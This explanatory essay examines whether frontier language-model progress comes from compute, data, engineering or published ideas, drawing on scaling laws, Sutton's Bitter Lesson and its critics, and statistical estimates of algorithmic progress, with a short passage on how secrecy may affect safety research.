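# Does frontier AI progress come from compute and in-house engineering or from published ideas?

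## The question and the terms it is argued in

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, learn from huge bodies of text to predict how a text continues. They have improved quickly since 2020. Over that time, developers used far more computation for training, collected better data, built large engineering teams and adopted new methods, many of which researchers had described in open papers. People who study the field disagree about how much each of these contributed at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models at a given date. The disagreement matters in practice because leading firms now withhold many of the details of how they build their models, and the effect of that secrecy depends on which of these factors matter most to progress.

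One view is that frontier progress comes mainly from a firm's own chips, datasets and engineering know-how, all of which it keeps if it stops publishing. The opposing view is that progress depends on ideas that circulate among firms and universities. On this view, if the field stops publishing, progress slows because each firm has to work out for itself what it would otherwise have read. Firms would still have the papers already published and their own researchers' ideas, but they would lose new ideas from elsewhere. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, add the possibility that leading firms hold proprietary techniques that give them a lasting edge. These techniques may well be ideas, but their owners lose nothing by keeping them secret.

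The secrecy asymmetry is the claim that secrecy harms safety research (finding out whether models behave as intended, and making them do so) more than it harms capability research (making them more able). Its proponents reason that a firm can keep improving its models in secret, while much safety research depends on outsiders who need access to the models and knowledge of how they work. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) makes one version of this argument. It predicts that in a secret project only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a milestone. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, firms may also hold back their own safety findings, though the evidence for this is limited and anecdotal.

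### The four inputs

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model or run experiments, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 3e23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2e25 to train GPT-4 in 2023. Such estimates cover only the run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on disclosures by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that most of their research compute went to other work, much of it to experiments.

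Data is the material a model learns from. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents containing about 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

In-house engineering is the work of making a method run reliably and efficiently at large scale, and much of it is never published. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues describes some of this work in its list of contributions. Two people led the research, four developed an optimized implementation of the transformer (the network design that nearly all large language models use), and three built the datasets. A rival could apply the paper's equations immediately but would still need fast code of its own.

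An algorithmic idea is a method that others can write down and reuse, such as a network architecture or a rule for spending a compute budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) supplied a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and more than four times its text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on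 a large range of tasks.

These examples can fit more than one category. WebText2 consists of web pages whose links on the forum Reddit had earned at least 3 "karma", the forum's measure of approval. The documents are data, but the filter is an idea that can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who reads it can build a similar collection.

Tuning also falls between engineering and ideas. During training, a developer gradually makes smaller adjustments to the model, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, because the adjustments have not yet shrunk. Shorter training therefore looked less effective than it was, which contributed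 to the advice to favour larger models over more text. Choosing a schedule is routine engineering that a team might settle quickly and never mention, but here it helped skew a rule that much of the field followed for two years.

Compute and ideas also overlap, because testing whether an idea works takes compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, cites a remark by Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

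Published statistics rarely use the fourfold division. Mertens and colleagues measure a developer-specific advantage, which is the higher performance one firm gets from the same compute at the same date. This measure combines the effects of good datasets, fine-tuning methods and engineering skill. Ho's term "software progress" covers both better algorithms and better data. A large value for either measure could therefore come from ideas, data or engineering, and secrecy affects these quite differently.

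### Importance, publication and rediscovery

An idea can matter a great deal even if its publication matters little. If DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues worked, had kept the Chinchilla rule to itself, the rule would have been just as useful to DeepMind. A rival with enough chips could have run a similar series of experiments, none of them on a model much above 16 billion parameters, at a time when the largest models had over 500 billion. Publication saved rivals the work of running those experiments and the time it would have taken to think of them. How much this helped depends on whether they would have found the rule within three months or gone on training oversized models for years. The paper's influence can't show how long they would have taken, because nobody had a reason to rediscover the rule once it was published.

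Published ideas also take time to put into use. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a firm with little compute trying to follow the leaders would first need time to work out which details of a rival's innovation mattered, and would then need a new training run lasting perhaps three months. In principle, a firm that learns from the frontier should need fewer experiments and can devote more of its research compute to final runs. Epoch AI found that pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

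### Training and scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, it learns from examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training cost, but post-training at the frontier is no longer so cheap. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

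A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources behind it. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In the basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, the loss falls toward a floor as a power of the resource:

L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

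Here C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the floor that the loss cannot go below however large C gets, k is a constant, and α is an exponent that sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found α to be about 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. This is why developers think about compute in multiples.

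Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a form with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the last is the penalty for too little training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget, lowering one penalty raises the other. The Chinchilla rule minimizes their sum, which in practice means training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and many developers deliberately train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards.

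No theorem guarantees that any of these curves will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes, so a line fitted to small runs may give wrong predictions at a scale thousands of times larger.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Scaling laws let researchers express any improvement as an amount of compute. Suppose method A needs 3e24 FLOP to reach a certain benchmark score and method B needs 1e24. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is then 3. Davidson and colleagues used this measure to compare post-training techniques that improve different skills, and judged that most of those they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

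Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. If method B has a gain of 3 over method A, a run of 1e24 FLOP with B has an effective compute of 3e24 FLOP in terms of A. Likewise, if developers use 5 times as much compute as a year earlier and their methods have become 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 15-fold. Software progress is the efficiency part of this growth, meaning the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The threefold yearly efficiency gain is illustrative, as estimates of the real figure vary enormously.

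A single number for the gain is accurate only if a method helps equally at every scale, and some methods do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Ho, the transformer's gain was 6.3 at 1e15 FLOP and 26 at 3e16. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the smaller model look very efficient because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. A developer cannot use that apparent gain to surpass its best existing model.

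The 5 in the example is close to the measured rate. The 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and lists Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Frontier models here are those trained with the most compute, which are not necessarily the most capable. Training compute has grown because developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and use better chips. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 show a 67-fold increase in a little under three years, or about 4.5 times a year, which is fairly close to the trend.

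Growth has been uneven. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the scaling of pre-training and attributes it to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Many firms also no longer disclose how much compute they use, so some recent points on the curve are outside estimates.

### Dividing credit and removing an input

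In the earlier example, compute grew 5 times and efficiency 3 times in a year. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute and efficiency for 41%. Researchers make the same kind of division for real models, often using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for instance, credits 60–95% of past performance gains to the scaling of compute.

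The progress that would remain if one input were removed can be larger or smaller than the other input's share. If the new methods in the example had never been published, developers might have found half of them anyway, and the loss would be smaller than 41%. Or developers might have declined to pay for five times the compute without methods that made good use of it, and the loss would be larger. Removing the extra compute would also change what the methods contributed. A method whose gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did in the comparison with the LSTM, would have given less than a factor of 3 on the previous year's budget, and some methods would not have been discovered because there was too little compute for the experiments.

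Model size and data are a clear example of inputs that depend on each other. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times the data to avoid a penalty, and that returns diminish if either one stays fixed while the other grows. It is still possible to divide the improvement from a larger model and a larger dataset into two shares. But a developer who treated the larger share as a forecast and spent less on the other input would have gained less than expected.

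Mertens and colleagues report both a Shapley division and a calculation they call counterfactual, which changes one factor at a time in their fitted equation. The calculation assumes that the rest of the equation would have stayed the same, and that assumption is what people disagree about. Ho gives the example of GPT-4 trained with ten times the compute and only the techniques of its day. Records of released models include no such run, so someone would have to train that model to find out how good it would be.

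## The historical case that computation beats built-in knowledge

The best-known argument for the power of computation is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation eventually win by a large margin. He is a founder of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work. Supporters of ever larger language models often cite the essay, but its claim is narrower than the ones they use it to support.

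### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He says researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, building in what people know about the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and this does help at first. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. By then the built-in knowledge has made the system complicated and less able to use the extra computation, and a simpler method overtakes it. The lesson is bitter because researchers have to give up an approach they like, one modelled on how they believe they think.

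He gives four cases. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that also played against themselves to learn to estimate how good a position was.

The third case is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which many entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Those entries lost to hidden Markov models, which work out statistically what a speaker most probably said. Rogers (2026), in slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. The last case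 is computer vision. Researchers used to write programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or other hand-designed features. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced those programs.

Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they are given: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning. He concludes that, because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in their own ideas of space, objects or symmetry and build in only the methods a system needs to discover such things for itself.

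### General methods are ideas too

In all four cases, a general method with the computation to run it beat built-in knowledge of a particular domain. Search, learning by self-play, hidden Markov models and the convolutional networks used in vision are all algorithmic ideas. Sutton acknowledges this when he writes of speech recognition that computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". The essay therefore supports the claim that the ideas worth having are those that become more valuable as compute grows, as the transformer did in the comparison with the LSTM, but it does not show that compute matters more than ideas.

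Chess helps show what computation and built-in knowledge each contributed. A chess program searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, then scores the positions it reaches and works back to the best first move. According to the physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on Sutton's essay, Deep Blue used custom-built chips and could evaluate about 200 million positions a second at its peak. At three minutes a move, that comes to 36 billion positions. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) means examining about 35^d positions. If Deep Blue had examined every continuation, it would have looked not quite 7 moves ahead.

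Deep Blue instead used alpha–beta search, a method that researchers had worked out by the 1960s. It abandons a line of play once it establishes that one of the players would never allow it, and it still finds the same best move as a full search. In the ideal case, it needs to examine only about 35^(d/2) positions to look d moves ahead, so 36 billion positions are enough for nearly 14 moves. A program without it would need 36 billion times as much computation to search that far. For a machine that could examine only a million positions, the factor would be about a million. These figures are only illustrative, because real programs fall short of the ideal and Deep Blue followed some lines much further than others. Even so, they show that alpha–beta search helps more on a faster machine, and that Deep Blue's speed would have been much less useful without it.

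Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge, which Sutton's account leaves out. Nielsen, drawing on a paper by three members of the Deep Blue team, reports that the machine scored positions using roughly 8,000 features. One of them concerned rooks, which are stronger on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks. If the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus it would get on an unblocked file. The team considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Many features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. Nielsen therefore considers Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge.

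The best defense of Sutton's view is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, taught itself by self-play and soon played better than any human. Nielsen accepts this as support for Sutton, but he guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a system built on AlphaZero's approach, though he admits he has no evidence. If he is right, removing human knowledge only became the better choice once there was enough compute.

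Go shows more clearly how long a method can wait for hardware. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a precursor in TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro had trained by reinforcement learning to play backgammon. He called AlphaGo in some sense "merely a scaling up" of that process, though by a large factor and with an innovation in how the program searched. Tesauro had published his work in the early 1990s, so for over twenty years the basic idea was easier to get than the compute. But DeepMind's researchers could read about TD-Gammon instead of having to invent it, and nobody can say how much time that saved them.

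### Replies to the essay

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that supposedly general systems are full of human design. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. He estimated that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. For most problems, someone also had to choose a suitable network and training method.

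Brooks counts training data as built-in knowledge too. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light. A developer could teach the network this by collecting and labeling enough images, but Brooks thinks that would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human input.

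Sutton had already granted part of this, writing that the only such knowledge modern vision networks still use is convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution assumes far less about the world than a catalogue of shapes does, so Brooks's criticism doesn't refute the trend Sutton describes, though it does refute the idea that human ingenuity has become unnecessary. According to Brooks, people now put that ingenuity into network design, training methods and datasets, which are also where AI firms employ their researchers and engineers.

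Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some chip designers thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip had gone from one year to twenty. Nielsen expected a gradual slowdown, but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold over the next few decades. Few organizations then spent more than a few thousand dollars on training a network, but he added that they might become willing to spend many millions.

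Higher spending mattered a great deal, since part of the growth in frontier training compute came from developers buying more chips. Sutton described a different process, in which computation gets cheaper and every researcher who waits can afford more of it. The chips a firm buys are available only to that firm. Brooks warned in 2019 that training costs were already beyond individuals and even large university departments.

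Nielsen mainly objects that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without saying when. A researcher planning the next five or ten years can't tell from the essay whether to rely on domain knowledge, computation or both. Built-in knowledge is also still ahead in some fields. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that standard deep learning is almost hopeless for some problems in particle physics unless researchers build in the symmetries that physical laws obey. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply that Sutton's lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Language fits that description fairly well, since linguists have nothing as compact or exact as the symmetries of physics, so one would expect the lesson to hold for language models.

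Nielsen's other counterexample is factoring, or splitting a whole number into primes, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster hardware. Factoring is not usually considered AI, but Nielsen thinks that excluding it for that reason means choosing only the problems where human understanding has struggled. His example does show that ideas can contribute more than hardware over several decades.

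Rogers asks why, if more compute is the solution, scaling also requires more data and developers adjust their mix of training data to suit benchmarks. Sutton mentions "huge training sets" in speech recognition, but he explains the pattern by computation alone. That explanation fits games best. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a program can generate its own data by playing itself, and more compute means more data. For speech and vision, someone has to collect recordings and pictures, and cheaper computation does not provide them. Language models are closer to speech recognition in this respect, because their training begins with text that people wrote.

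Compute can also depend on ideas, because somebody has to be convinced that it is worth buying. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI as a company that lacked DeepMind's money and staff and bet on the scaling hypothesis, the belief that simple methods would become powerful if the networks were large enough. To pay for the compute, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Branwen's examples of simple methods include the transformer, which Google researchers had published. He describes the hypothesis as a truth that OpenAI knew and others did not, but it was not secret for long. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers published strong evidence for it in the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

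### Sutton on language models since 2025

Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it an interesting question whether the essay's lesson applies to them. He said they clearly use massive computation, and can go on doing so "up to the limits of the Internet", but they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and to replace language models. Language models would then be another example of the lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

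Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added later, and pointed out that models had already achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge is possible in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this happens because people get locked into their approach. He also thought mathematics was a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is largely computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned.

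The 2019 essay supports either reading, depending on whether training on human text counts as building in knowledge. Designers programmed very little linguistics into language models, which makes the models look like the general methods Sutton favours, but nearly everything they learn in pre-training comes from people. The leading systems are still language models, although their developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, much as Patel proposed.

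Sutton has since moved a little closer to Patel's position. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued that a purely generative model cannot identify which of its new outputs are good. But he accepted that systems that test their own results can make true discoveries. His examples included Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, which can run and test the code it writes.

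Sutton himself does not believe that compute is enough. In a 2025 interview for IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, he said that more computation helps but is not the core ingredient of intelligence. In July 2026 he started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. His announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". The company aims to build a system that learns continually on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses and a figure Brooks had cited in arguing against him in 2019.

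That month Sutton also spoke at the World AI Conference in China, where he repeated the bitter lesson and presented his design for such a system. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he admitted nobody can build it yet and said human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. Sutton has a company to promote and has held these views for decades, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the field needs next. But he doesn't think compute is sufficient, so citing him for that view misrepresents him.

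### What four cases can establish

Sutton chose his cases to illustrate the lesson, and he calls them some of its most prominent examples. He did not count general methods that had plenty of compute and still failed, or fields such as Cranmer's where built-in knowledge has kept its advantage. The pattern is still hard to dismiss as coincidence, because it appears in four different fields and took decades to develop in some of them. Sutton told Patel that the pattern was observed over one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

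The cases don't show how much of the progress came from compute and how much from ideas. Computers and methods improved over the same decades, and Sutton does not compare the old methods on new machines with the new methods on old ones. Nielsen guesses at one such comparison when he considers how AlphaZero's approach would have done in 1997. The cases also cover much longer periods than the few years for which a firm might slow its rivals by ceasing to publish.

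Sutton does not discuss publication. Researchers on both the winning and losing sides mostly published their methods, so none of his cases involves winners who kept their methods secret from the rest of the field.

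## Statistical breakdowns of progress in released models

Sutton's essay does not compare the effects of better methods and more computation. Researchers have tried to make that comparison for language models, using public records of each released model's size, amount of training text, release date and score on some test. Records of a few hundred models are enough to estimate the rate of software progress. It is much harder to find out where that progress came from, which is what matters for secrecy.

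### Adding time to a scaling law

In 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models* adapted this method from earlier work on image recognition and applied it to language models. Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu were its joint first authors. Their team collected data on over 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and had all the figures it needed for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The team measured performance by the loss on standard collections of text, such as a large set of Wikipedia articles.

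The team started from Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. It then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, at a constant exponential rate:

L = A·e^(−a·t)/N^α + B·e^(−b·t)/D^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set how fast the two penalties shrink with time alone. The team left out the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

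The team estimated the rate of progress by comparing the effect of time with the effect of more resources. Each year multiplies the data penalty by e^(−b). Multiplying the training text by e^(b/β) has the same effect, so the text needed for a given loss falls by that factor every year. By the same reasoning, the number of parameters needed falls by a factor of e^(a/α). Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed falls by the product of the two factors, e^(a/α + b/β). In the team's preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The team tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months.

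If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over those years, which accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The team warns that it did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in its data. The 22,000 figure comes from extending a trend across models of very different sizes.

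The team used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement between pairs of models among better methods, more text and larger models. Better methods account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (a design older than the transformer) to a 2016 LSTM, but about 13% from a 2018 transformer to Gopher in 2021. In the later comparison, more text accounts for 31% and larger models for 56%. The team's preferred explanation for the decline is that spending on compute grew faster, since it found no sign that methods improved more slowly after 2018.

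In the equation, "methods" covers everything that improved with time. The team says it cannot tell whether gains came from better text or from better use of the same text, and that it cannot reliably measure individual innovations. It estimated that the transformer brought a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress, but the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

### Developers choose their own compute

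The equation also gives every developer the same efficiency at the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. He adds that developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in smaller experiments, which makes the effects of methods and resources hard to separate.

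If the firms with the best methods also gather the most data, the regression will attribute some of the methods' effect to data. It will then overestimate the usefulness of data and underestimate yearly progress in efficiency. The opposite error can occur too, since a firm with much better methods might take the lead with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more. Data will then look less useful than it is, and progress in efficiency will look too fast.

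Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. When the hidden quality of a firm's methods had a 0.5 correlation with its dataset size, the regression gave 16.5%. With a correlation of −0.5, it gave 93%. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he let methods vary between firms.

Whitfill also suggests that the error in the real data could be large. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β, the exponent for data, at around 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given loss would have fallen by only about 10% a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, but Ho conceded in his February 2026 post for Epoch AI that it is "potentially quite a devastating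 rebuttal".

The factor of nine is probably too high, because part of the gap comes from fitting the curve without a floor. Without one, the curve has to flatten out in some other way, which makes the exponents smaller. That shrinks b along with β and leaves their ratio much the same, and the 2024 team reports that including a floor made no practical difference to its halving time. But this doesn't remove the bias. Whitfill thinks even its direction is hard to know, and he recommends running experiments or finding an event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

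### Later estimates of the rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around part of the problem. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute:

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its recipe, meaning its algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that gains from a better recipe would not be counted as gains from compute. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Since k averaged 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability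 fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range across the three families is 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute any developer has used to match a level of capability that an earlier model had reached. For models from 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median.

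Catch-up of this kind differs from progress at the frontier because a firm that follows can train on the outputs of existing models and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. The measure is also sensitive to single models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in its full version on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Grok 3, the first model in its data to reach one level of capability. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, although the field's methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 30,000 a year in the analysis, while for another level it falls by a factor of only 2. A reader objected that newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they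 answer, use less compute in training but more each time someone uses them. The analysis gives an overall estimate of a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He finds this hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common. He thinks better data explains much of the discrepancy, and he also takes seriously the argument in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a few methods became more valuable as compute grew.

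| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64×, as recalculated later |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |

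Policy documents cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the 2024 study's estimate of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. Over three years, 3-fold annual progress compounds to 27-fold, and 60-fold annual progress compounds to 216,000-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists the 2024 result alongside two similar figures, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 times a year based on falling prices. But the price estimate is about the cost of using a model and the 2024 result is about the cost of training one, so the two could easily have differed.

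The rate at which the compute needed for a given score falls is little evidence of how much publication contributed. The rate would be the same whether each large firm discovered the same improvements separately and kept them secret, or one firm published them and the rest copied them. To tell these two cases apart, a study must at least distinguish between firms.

### Adding the developer

Mertens and colleagues do this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models whose parameters anyone can download. They measure performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, using scores corrected for lucky guesses.

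A score y cannot go above 100%, so the team converts it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. The regression is then:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β0 + β·log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

C is training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out and captures progress shared across developers. The term ν depends only on the developer and captures its advantage over others. The term ε is what remains for the individual model. The team divided the sample into three periods, gave each of ten major developers its own term, and grouped the others by size.

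The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. This also makes it possible to express the other terms as compute. An advantage of δ is worth the same as multiplying compute by the factor M for which β·log10(M) = δ, which gives:

M = 10^(δ/β)

Models from July 2024 to March 2025 have a δ of 0.692 compared with those from October 2022 to September 2023. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed M = 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times the compute to get the same score. Between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.5 times a year, not far from the 2024 estimate. However, δ was already 0.702 in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, so on this measure all of the shared progress had happened by then.

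The factor changes a great deal with the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the major developers alone, and on the larger and smaller halves of their models. Converting those coefficients in the same way gives very different results:

| Sample | Models | β | δ, last period | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
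| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The values of δ in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample in the last row is the closest to the frontier. Extra compute had a smaller effect in that sample than in the full sample, and shared progress had a much larger one, though 61 models are few for estimating so many terms.

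### What "80 to 90 percent" refers to

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a notice from the research group that Thompson directs, summarizes the study as finding that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is only one of several different shares in the paper.

Differences in compute explain 32% of the variance in scores across the full sample and 45% among the major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14–34% of the variance and shared progress 3–10%. In the full sample, 47% of the variance is specific to individual models. These percentages depend on how much each factor varies. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If all the models had been trained with similar amounts of compute, it would have explained very little of the variance, however useful it was.

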